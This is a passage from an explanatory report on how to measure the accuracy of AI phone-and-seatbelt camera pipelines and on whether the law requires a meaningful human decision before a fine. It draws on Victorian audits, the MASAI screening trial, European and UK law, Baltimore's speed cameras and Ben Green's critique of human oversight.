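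If nobody checks the discards, the filter's detection rate appears to be 100 per cent, because the filter flagged every known offence. If staff check a random 1 per cent of the discards, they find 268 missed offences. Adding these to the known offences gives a detection rate of 99.9 per cent, still far too high. Each discard in the sample represents 100 discards, so staff need to multiply the 268 by 100 before adding them.

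| | Discards not checked | 1% checked, no correction | 1% checked, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent detection rate | 100% | 99.9% | 87.5% |
| Apparent false-positive rate | 100% | 94% | 14% |

Verification bias therefore makes the filter look better than it is at finding offences and much worse than it is at clearing innocent drivers. The correction works only if the discarded images that staff check are typical of the rest. If staff chose the clearest pictures, or took them all from two sites, multiplying the results by 100 would also multiply the error from that selection.

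### Sampling discarded images

If the true miss rate is one in 1,000, the chance of finding no offence in 3,000 randomly chosen discards is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. Finding none in a sample of that size therefore puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about one in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. In general, when a random sample contains no offences, the upper limit at that confidence level is about three divided by the sample size.

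If a check of 3,000 images found no missed offences, Victoria's pipeline could still be missing up to about 26,800, equal to 14 per cent of the number of infringements issued. Finding none in 30,000 images would lower that limit to about 2,700. At five seconds an image, checking 30,000 would take about 42 hours, compared with about 6,400 hours for the first human check of Victoria's 4.6 million flagged images.

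The people who check the sample also make mistakes, and their false reports can outnumber the real offences they find. Suppose 30 of the 30,000 images show offences and the checker, like the reviewer in the worked example, confirms 90 per cent of offences and 2 per cent of other images. The checker would report 27 real offences and about 600 false ones. Scaling up from the sample would then give an estimate of 560,000 missed offences, about 21 times the true number. A panel should therefore re-examine every suspected miss, which adds only about 630 cases.

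Checkers will also overlook offences, especially when only one image in 1,000 shows one. To correct for this, the authority could mix in staged pictures of offences. If checkers found 70 per cent of those, the authority would divide the number of confirmed misses by 0.7. The staged offences would need to be about as hard to spot as the real misses.

Even if the checkers made no mistakes, chance would make the estimate imprecise. Finding 30 offences in a sample of 30,000 discards would imply between about 18,000 and 38,000 missed offences across the programme. Sampling by score can narrow that range, because a discard that scored just below the threshold is more likely to show an offence than one that scored near zero. If one million discards just below the threshold contained 20,000 of the 26,800 missed offences, taking a quarter of the sample from that group would reduce the margin of error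 from about 9,600 offences either way to about 6,300, for the same amount of work. The camera would have to record each image's score before deleting the image.

### Staged offences and planted images

An authority can find out what the pipeline misses without using images of the public. It could close a road, have staff drive past a camera while holding phones or wallets or wearing seatbelts incorrectly, and record what every driver was holding. This tests the flash, the camera angle and the filter as well as the reviewers. If the filter flagged 180 of 200 passes with a phone, its detection rate would be between about 85 and 93 per cent for drivers like those in the test.

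Real drivers may be harder to detect, since some hide their phones. Staged tests are still worthwhile, though. In Essex Police's trial with actors, the software recognised far fewer people on the street than in the laboratory.

Test images planted in the reviewers' queue measure only human errors, but unlike the number of fines, they give separate results for each review tier. A contractor that knew which images were planted could prepare its staff for them, so someone other than the contractor should choose them.

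### Reviewing issued notices again

To estimate how many notices are wrongful, the authority can give new reviewers a random sample of issued notices, mixed with rejected cases so that the reviewers can't tell what was originally decided. Rechecking the rejected cases also reveals offences the original reviewers missed.

The number of notices that a second reviewer disputes is a poor estimate of the number that are wrongful. Suppose 30 of 3,000 notices are wrongful. A reviewer who misses 10 per cent of offences would dispute about 297 of the correct notices. If that reviewer also repeated 55 per cent of the original mistakes, as blinded second readers did in English breast screening, they would dispute only 13 or 14 of the wrongful ones. A panel with better evidence, such as video or a second camera angle, would have to settle each dispute, but it would never see the other 16 or 17 wrongful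 notices.

Giving the panel the whole sample would avoid that loss but would require 3,000 careful reviews instead of about 310. Reviewing a photograph again can't reveal a wrong speed limit or identify an object that is ambiguous in the picture, so the result is a minimum for all wrongful notices.

### Results for each offence, lighting condition and group

An overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness. If a filter misses 5 per cent of offences by day and 40 per cent at night, and nine-tenths of offences occur by day, it misses 8.5 per cent overall. An authority that sees only the overall figure might accept it without realising how much worse the filter performs at night.

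Authorities should report each stage's error rates by offence, lighting, type of vehicle and, where lawful, occupant group. A lorry's high cab changes the camera's view of the driver's lap, and a pale seatbelt may be hard to see against a pale shirt. Error rates can also differ widely between groups of people, as the tests of the police face database showed.

Each group needs a sample large enough to be judged on its own. If a check of 3,000 discarded images finds no missed offences, but only 150 of the images were taken at night, the upper limit on the miss rate is about one in 1,000 overall and one in 50 at night. Separate results for each stage also help to locate a fault. If fines for phone use fell at night, these results would show whether the filter had flagged fewer images or the reviewers had rejected more.

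### What programmes check in practice

Victoria has the parts of a good testing system but has not maintained them. The state's Department of Justice and Community Safety uses 21 performance indicators from the contract with Jenoptik, and eight of them cover how accurately the cameras, software and reviewers work. VAGO found that the department does its own sampling of Jenoptik's data for some indicators but relies on unverified figures from Jenoptik for others.

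One indicator requires clear and usable images of at least 95 per cent of passing cars, so Jenoptik could meet it even if one car in 20 produced no usable image. Offences in those cars would be false negatives for the whole programme, but checking a sample of discarded usable images or testing the reviewers would not reveal them.

The department also pays a separate company to test changes to the software, which is sensible because Jenoptik would otherwise be judging its own product. In March 2024, after such tests, the department approved a change, and Jenoptik tried it on two cameras. The department has no records of what happened after May 2024, so it could not be sure of the version in use until December 2025. A miss rate applies only to a particular version and threshold, so if the department had checked discards in 2025, it could not have been certain which software it was testing.

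Victoria's department does some of the work needed to measure accuracy by running its own checks of the filter. VAGO's report doesn't include a miss rate from those checks, so the public doesn't learn the result.

Queensland runs weekly audits, but they can reveal offences the AI missed only if they include images it rejected. Those images never leave the camera, so an audit of cases held by the contractor or the Revenue Office would test only the human decisions.

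The number of images checked is little help on its own in judging a pipeline's accuracy, as a trial in England shows. *Two weeks, 19,000 road offences* (Musa, 2026) reports that trailers outside fire stations in Birmingham and Wolverhampton photographed passing vehicles for 13 days in March 2026. Nobody received a fine. The West Midlands Combined Authority's announcement, *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning*, says that human operators checked the technology's accuracy on 8,024 images, but does not give the result or explain how they chose the images.

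If the operators checked only flagged images, they measured the filter's precision but not how many offences it missed. If they checked 8,024 random discards and found no offence, probably fewer than about one in 2,700 discarded images contained one. A random sample of the same size from all the images would include both flagged and discarded ones. At an offence rate of 1 per cent, it would contain about 80 offences, and if the filter had caught 72 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 81 to 95 per cent.

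The result also matters for the trial's headline figure of almost 19,000 offences. The authority describes its counts as potential offences found in "initial image scans". They add up to 19,145. Luck's *Motorists urged to belt up and switch off* gives slightly lower seatbelt counts, which bring the total to 18,995. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about precision. If the counts are unreviewed flags and the same share would lead to fines as in Victoria, the true number is fewer than 800. The operators may have found the filter to be far more precise than that, but without their result the total doesn't show how many offences there were.

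### Deletion and testing

An authority needs to keep some pictures of car interiors to test its software, but it should not keep millions for that purpose. The privacy notice for an earlier English trial, National Highways' *Mobile Phone and Seatbelt Detection Trial (ends March 2025)*, lists pictures of a vehicle's occupants among the data it may collect "if a potential offence is identified". If a trial saved only those pictures, testers could not sample the rest.

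In Victoria, the conflict led to breaches of the six-month limit on images kept for monitoring. The department's procedure let it keep images indefinitely if it used them to improve the software. It also emailed rejected images to Jenoptik to ask about particular decisions, and some stayed in its files for more than six months. Jenoptik's backup system kept images for seven years until February 2026, when the company changed the system because of VAGO's audit.

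The department blamed some of the delay on VAGO. It said it had kept the accuracy-test images because VAGO had requested information for a separate audit of revenue from fines. VAGO replied that the department had not told it that complying would mean keeping images beyond the limit. In trying to check the programme, both organisations contributed to keeping private images too long.

A small random sample would avoid most of this. The camera could select one in 1,000 discards, crop out the number plate, remove the time and place, and send the picture to a checker. In Victoria that would be about 33 pictures a day, or under three minutes' work at five seconds each. The checker could record whether there was an offence, along with the score, the lighting and the software version. The system could still delete the picture within Victoria's 24-hour limit.

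The extra loss of privacy would be small. People in Victoria already look at about 4.6 million flagged images, most of which lead to no fine, and the sample would add about 27,000, or 0.6 per cent. With no number plate attached, nobody could use the sample to fine anyone. However, nobody could check the checker's answers later unless the authority kept the pictures. It could keep them for a few weeks, well within the six-month limit for monitoring, for a panel and an outside auditor to examine.

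Developers also want old images to test new versions of the software. An alternative is to run the old and new versions on live images, delete the images both reject, and send human reviewers those on which the versions disagree. This would show which version finds more offences, but not how many offences both miss. To test repeatedly on the same images, the authority could build a permanent collection from staged drives, with the consent of everyone pictured.

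### A randomised trial of AI sorting in breast screening

No Australian programme has published a randomised comparison of its pipeline with another way of reviewing images, but Swedish researchers have made such a comparison in breast screening. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

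In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or above, but radiologists were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their reading. For the 1 per cent with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read.

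In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the main result, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. The table combines the two sets of results. The number of women recalled without cancer is the number of recalls minus the number of detected cancers.

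| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

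In the AI group, screening needed 44 per cent fewer readings and detected 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, for which the ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the researchers' target of ruling out an increase of 20 per cent or more, but a small increase is still possible.

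The higher sensitivity deserves some caution because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have surfaced after more than two years, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which makes it less likely that the extra cases were mostly harmless.

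MASAI is good evidence that software can direct human attention well. But at least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial did not test the step that matters most for cameras, where a filter discards most images before anyone sees them. The trial also changed the number of readers, the marks and the recall instructions together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, came closer to testing the software alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers in the trial as two radiologists (95 per cent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). The review also pooled detection rates from MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advised against using the result because the three studies addressed different questions.

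### What a camera trial would randomise and count

A camera trial could randomly assign each passing vehicle either to the existing pipeline or to reviewers who look at every image. Suppose reviewers alone would confirm 6 offences per 1,000 vehicles and the pipeline 5.4. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 250,000 vehicles in each group, and the reviewer-only group would need about 350 hours of review. The reviewers might do worse than the pipeline, because people tend to miss offences this rare.

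Such a trial would be a poor way to measure wrongful notices. If 1 per cent of notices were wrongful, each group would produce only about 15 wrongful notices, and even a doubling could go unnoticed. The trial would also let strangers see the occupants of 250,000 vehicles, when a sample of 30,000 discarded images could measure the filter's misses.

Randomising flagged images would be more useful. Each image could be randomly assigned to one reviewer or two, to a blind or an informed second reviewer, or to a screen that shows the software's box immediately or only after the reviewer decides. Victoria's cameras flag about 5,600 images a day, so a trial could collect 100,000 in under three weeks. Each reviewer should work under both arrangements, as the Swedish radiologists did, so that neither arrangement happens to get the better staff.

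For each arrangement, researchers would count confirmed offences, innocent drivers confirmed as offenders, offences wrongly rejected and hours of work. They should also analyse each image in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if something goes wrong. In MASAI, 342 women in the AI group received standard reading because of software failures, but the researchers kept them in that group, since failures are part of how a system performs.

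The hardest part is establishing whether an offence occurred. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, so MASAI could count interval cancers, but a missed phone offence leaves no trace once the image is deleted. A camera trial would therefore need planted images, a panel with better evidence and, if it compared different filters or thresholds, a sample of the images each one discarded.

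Randomising camera sites and counting crashes would show whether the cameras make roads safer, which is separate from whether the pipeline is accurate. A pipeline could judge every photograph correctly and still have little effect on road deaths. Victoria cannot yet measure the effect on safety. VAGO found that the department had collected no baseline data on crashes linked to phones and seatbelts before enforcement began, and existing crash records do not reliably identify those causes.

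## Whether the law requires a human decision and what counts as one

Where the law requires a person to decide whether to issue a fine, even a very accurate filter cannot lawfully issue one by itself. In a human decision, someone examines the evidence and can reject the case. In a decision that a human merely signs, someone approves the case, but the result would have been the same without their review. In a fully automated decision, the software's output leads to a notice without anyone's approval. European regulators do not count clicking "confirm" on every image as a human decision, because it protects drivers no better than software alone would.

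### Authority, evidence, competence and time

In 2018 the EU's data protection regulators, then called the Article 29 Working Party, adopted guidelines containing the tests lawyers cite most often for what counts as a human decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Adding a token reviewer does not exempt an organisation from the rules on automated decisions.

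In Australia's aged-care system, human assessors visit older people and record their needs, but a computer tool sets the level of support. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the assessors had no authority to override the tool, even when it gave less support to people whose health had got worse. The software therefore made the decision, although a person did much of the work. When iTnews reported, the Senate had passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not yet passed it.

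Uber drivers took the company to court in the Netherlands after it deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had.

A camera contractor's reviewers see a cropped picture that omits some of the relevant evidence, so an official who can see the whole file must decide whether to fine.

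The 2018 guidelines set no minimum time for a review, but a reviewer needs enough time to consider the evidence. A short average time proves little, since a reviewer can reject a picture of two empty hands in a second. The time reviewers spend on the cases they confirm is a better guide to whether they considered the evidence.

Drivers can rarely apply any of these tests themselves. In WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow*, Avinash Singh, the traffic lawyer who criticised appeals in Western Australia, says drivers have no transparent way to check how thorough the review was.

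In Adelaide, the state government and the city council disagree over whether people decide parking fines. The council's camera cars photograph parked vehicles, and AI flags possible breaches. In November 2026 the state's premier, Peter Malinauskas, proposed requiring an inspector to put a ticket on the vehicle or hand it to the driver. He said the rule was aimed at fines decided solely by a camera car and AI, according to UA.News' *South Australia plans ban on ticketless parking fines*. But the council says a trained officer reviews the photographs and decides whether there is enough evidence, according to techAU's *SA wants tickets on windscreens, not AI parking fines in the mail* (2026).

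The council says two staff members must independently check each case, which would make these human decisions. Raffaele Ciriello, an academic at the University of Sydney, warns in Head Topics' *Adelaide Council Parking Fines Withdrawn At High Rate Amid Oversight Concerns* that the volume of flagged cases can overwhelm staff and turn their review into a rubber stamp. The camera cars led to 31,373 fines in 2024–25, or about 86 a day, which two people could check carefully. But if staff also had to reject 20 flagged cases for each fine, as the contractors do in Queensland and Victoria, they would have to check about 1,800 cases a day. Whether Ciriello is right therefore depends on how many flagged cases the staff reject, which neither account includes.

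### The European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A fine has a legal effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.

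The article therefore allows a country to authorise automatic fines if its law includes suitable safeguards, such as a right to have a person look at the case afterwards. The filter can also discard images without human review, because clearing a driver has no legal effect on that driver.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited the argument that an organisation's software only gives advice and someone else makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a bank then refused a loan, and it said the decision was the bank's. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

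By that reasoning, a filter's flag could itself be a decision if reviewers confirmed almost every flagged image without really checking it. In SCHUFA, the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The contractors in Queensland and Victoria reject about 95 per cent of flagged images, so they don't just follow the software. A high confirmation rate would be harder to interpret, because careful reviewers would also confirm nearly every image from a very precise filter. A court would therefore need to know how reviewers checked the images as well as how often they agreed with the filter.

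When police and similar authorities process data to investigate or prosecute crimes, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. It sets out what each member state's law must contain. Article 11 requires states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. The article also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or biometric data. Whether the GDPR or the directive applies to a traffic fine depends on who issues it and how national law classifies the offence, so a police force and a city parking office may have to follow different rules.

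### The United Kingdom's 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR's rule when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

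The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so they could require more of reviewers or accept a very brief check as a human decision.

Similar provisions cover the police. A picture of a driver holding a phone is not normally sensitive data, but the biometric data used in face recognition is. Police can therefore base a solely automated decision on a face match only with the person's explicit consent or where a law requires or authorises it. They can withhold the usual safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

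Other laws may still require a person to make the decision. British police can offer a driver a fixed penalty by post when a constable has "reason to believe" that an offence has occurred, and software does not count as a constable. If the driver contests the allegation, the prosecution must prove the offence in the usual way, as the law firm B P Collins notes in *AI Traffic Cameras Become Central To Broader Road Safety Plans*. A human decision before the notice is sent also protects drivers who don't go to court.

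### Two people for face recognition

The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually without their active involvement. Under Article 14(5), the organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover cameras that look for phones and seatbelts, or systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

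Both people have to confirm the match, so either can prevent a wrongful stop. The Metropolitan Police's practice at Romford, where street officers could overrule the control room and stop someone, would have failed this test. But the word "separately" does not clearly bar the second person from knowing the first one's answer. According to the Act's preamble, the two can come from different organisations, one can be the system's operator, and automatically logging their separate checks is enough. A second reviewer who knows the first one's answer would probably satisfy the rule, although English breast-screening readers who knew a colleague's decisions seem to have copied some of them.

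The rule does not require new evidence either, so the same resemblance between two photographs could mislead both people.

The article exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exemption isn't automatic, but governments can legislate for it. Police are among the main users of this technology, so the rule could cover few of the identifications that lead to arrests. Police who use the exemption must still follow Article 5, which prohibits basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on live face recognition.

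The two-person rule does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

### Police approval in Baltimore

Baltimore's speed cameras show that a legal requirement for human approval can fail to prevent obvious errors. Maryland law required a police officer to inspect the recorded images and sign a statement that the vehicle had been speeding. In December 2012 *The Baltimore Sun* reported that one driver had nevertheless received a $40 ticket for driving at 38 miles per hour when his car was stopped at a red light.

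Xerox, which ran the cameras, admitted that month that about 5 per cent of the tickets from five of them were wrong. The consultancy URS then audited the system as it had operated in 2012 and found that more than 10 per cent of tickets were wrong and another 26 per cent questionable. City officials had put the error rate at about a quarter of 1 per cent. The city received the audit in 2013 but didn't publish it, and the *Sun* revealed the results in January 2014. At about 700,000 tickets a year, an error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 70,000 wrong tickets annually.

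The officers had the authority to reject a ticket and, in at least some cases, the evidence they needed. In Baltimore, the pictures showed that the car had not moved, but on England's motorways, nothing in the file showed that the camera was applying the wrong limit.

Other speed errors were harder to see but still possible to check, because each ticket had time-stamped photographs. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour covers about 59 feet a second, so it should move about 29 feet between two pictures taken half a second apart. An officer could find the error by comparing the car's position with the road markings, but not by checking only that a car and a number plate were visible.

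Checking 700,000 tickets a year at one minute each would take about 32 hours of work a day, or five or six officers working six-hour shifts every day. At five seconds each, one officer could check them all in under three hours a day, but could do little more than glance at each picture.

A signature on a ticket doesn't even show who reviewed it. In 2011 the city's police found that up to 2,000 red-light camera tickets carried the electronic signature of an officer who had died the year before. They blamed a computer fault, so another officer may well have reviewed those tickets, but the signature didn't show that.

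A better law would have required evidence that the review worked. Planting tickets with known errors, for example, could have exposed the problem before any driver had to complain.

### The proposal to remove human review in New South Wales

Transport for NSW told Gizmodo Australia that a person reviewed every possible phone offence before the driver was fined (*Sydney’s Phone Detection Cameras Use AI*, 2023). The agency's 2026 proposal would end that review. According to WhichCar, it would automate the whole process for both phone and seatbelt cameras, from taking the picture to issuing the penalty notice.

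WhichCar cites no bill and says the proposal has yet to go before the state government. It links the proposal to the state's 2026 Road Safety Action Plan, which includes trials of technology for "automated enforcement" of high-risk behaviour. That phrase could also describe the existing cameras, so it doesn't show that the government has agreed to remove the reviewers.

Australia has no general right to a human decision like the one in the GDPR. The Vietnamese news agency report *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) describes a bill that Kate Chaney, a federal MP, introduced in September 2026. It would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and allow a review. The bill was still before the House of Representatives in November. It concerns the federal government, so it would probably not cover state camera fines.

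Courts could still object to automatic fines. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), most of the judges in a federal appeal held that a computer-generated tax letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. New South Wales would therefore probably need legislation to protect automatic notices from challenge.

Revenue NSW, which makes the final check on camera fines, once had software that selected people with unpaid fines and ordered banks to take money from their accounts. The agency later added a member of staff to authorise the orders. In *The new machinery of government* (2021), the state's Ombudsman warned that adding a "human-on-top" just to authenticate a machine's output does not necessarily make the process lawful. Keeping one official to approve fines in bulk therefore might not solve the state's legal problem.

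The case for removing human review rests on three premises.

**Reviewers confirm most of the cases they see.** In New South Wales, they seem to confirm about 85 per cent of seatbelt cases. But that figure probably reflects the contractor's check as well as the software. The proposal would apparently remove the contractor's reviewers too.

The state could raise the threshold so that the software fined only drivers whose images scored very high. That might keep wrongful notices rare, but more offenders would escape fines. The proposal depends on how often the highest-scoring images are wrong, which the state has not published.

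**Review takes time, but its estimated cost is small compared with the fines.** Collis reports that the state issued about 130,000 phone fines and 126,000 seatbelt fines from cameras in 2024–25. If officials confirm 84.5 per cent of cases, they reviewed about 303,000, which would take about 5,000 hours at one minute each. If the contractor passes on 5 per cent of flagged images, its staff checked about 6 million, which would take another 8,400 hours at five seconds each. At an assumed A$100 an hour, the reviews would cost about A$1.3 million a year, compared with more than A$100 million in fines.

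The cost could be several times higher, because the contractor's pass rate in New South Wales is unknown and many cases need more than one check. Even then, it would be a small share of the revenue, so cost is a poor reason to remove the reviewers.

Delay is a better argument for removing human reviewers. A commentary on the Australian business site Switzer mentions a driver who received almost A$20,000 in fines and nearly 200 demerit points. That driver might have stopped offending if the first notice had come sooner. Drivers who are notified within a day are also more likely to remember what they were holding. But review takes only seconds or minutes of work per case, so the delay must come mainly from queues and post, which the state could shorten while keeping the reviewers.

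New South Wales addressed late notice of parking fines in 2025 by ending ticketless fines. Councils must now leave a fine or a notification on the vehicle, according to the motoring organisation NRMA. An official cannot leave a ticket on a moving car, but the state could send a prompt message that a case is under review.

Drivers can ask Revenue NSW for a free review. If the state removed the earlier checks, that review would be the first time a person looked at the case, and only drivers who asked would get one. In Adelaide, drivers requested reviews of 2,199 of the 31,373 camera-car fines issued in 2024–25, or about 7 per cent.

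If a fifth of wrongly fined drivers asked for a review and 80 per cent of those reviews succeeded, appeals would correct only 16 per cent of the wrongful notices. The Switzer commentary argues that the question is whether the system is fair at scale, not whether each person can challenge a notice. That is right, because appeals are not a substitute for checking every case.

The appeal argument is stronger in law than in practice. European law accepts human intervention after an automated decision as a safeguard if legislation authorises the decision. But the New South Wales agency promised more in 2019, when it cited human checks as well as the courts to justify presuming that a phone-shaped object was a phone. It can't use the courts alone to justify both the presumption and the removal of the checks.

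These answers do not prove that every fine needs a human decision. A trial could run the automatic system in the background while people continued to decide. If a panel with better evidence found that the software would have sent fewer wrongful notices than the reviewers did, while catching the same number of offences, the case for removing human review would be much stronger.

### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

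In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that such policies can make flawed systems seem acceptable without correcting them. He presents evidence that people are poor overseers, and he wants governments to prove that the whole arrangement works before they adopt it, rather than simply remove the people.

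He starts from the claim that governments use the promise of human oversight to justify systems they would otherwise struggle to defend. There is good evidence for this in policing and traffic enforcement. The Home Office answered concerns about bias in its face recognition software by pointing to trained reviewers, and Transport for NSW pointed to human checks when it asked for the presumption about phones.

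Green next argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. They often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and they may override it when it is right. Training and explanations of the algorithm's output don't reliably prevent these errors. For face recognition, the London trials and the experiments on unfamiliar faces support his claim.

The premise is weaker for traffic cameras. Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where the person reviewing can't see the right answer. A camera reviewer can often see whether a driver's hand is empty. The contractors' staff reject millions of flagged images, most of which probably show no offence, so fining every driver in them would be far worse than having staff review them. Green's general conclusion doesn't show that these reviewers miss easy errors, though they may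 still miss difficult ones.

He then argues that oversight gives a false sense of security and shifts blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it. Baltimore fits the claim about false security, since police approval did not prevent thousands of errors and may have made the city's very low error rate easier to believe. Detroit fits the claim about blame, because the police chief blamed poor investigative work for an arrest that began with a face match.

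A named human decision-maker can improve accountability, because a court can ask the officer what they saw and why they confirmed the offence. If nobody made the decision, the agency may be able to say only that the score was above the threshold. This benefit disappears if the officer cannot remember the case or approved it without looking, so the agency should record a reason for each decision to fine.

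Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, under which agencies could no longer assume that human oversight works. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could not use the system without democratic approval. For a camera programme, the evidence could include results from planted images, a check of discarded images and how long reviewers spend on confirmed cases.

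One objection is that the approval could become a formality, as a reviewer's signature can. CarExpert reports that Queensland already required an ethical risk assessment for its phone and seatbelt cameras, but the programme had not undergone one. The state's auditor also found that the department had not done enough to control the privacy risks, even though people reviewed potential offences. Approval before launch would also miss later faults, such as those that followed the upgrade to England's motorway cameras.

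Repeated testing would answer much of this objection, particularly if the agency had to suspend fines when it missed a test or the results were too poor. The law could require such testing and suspensions and still keep the human decision. Maryland's rule made officers responsible for each ticket but didn't require the city to show that their approval caught errors, as Green's proposal would.
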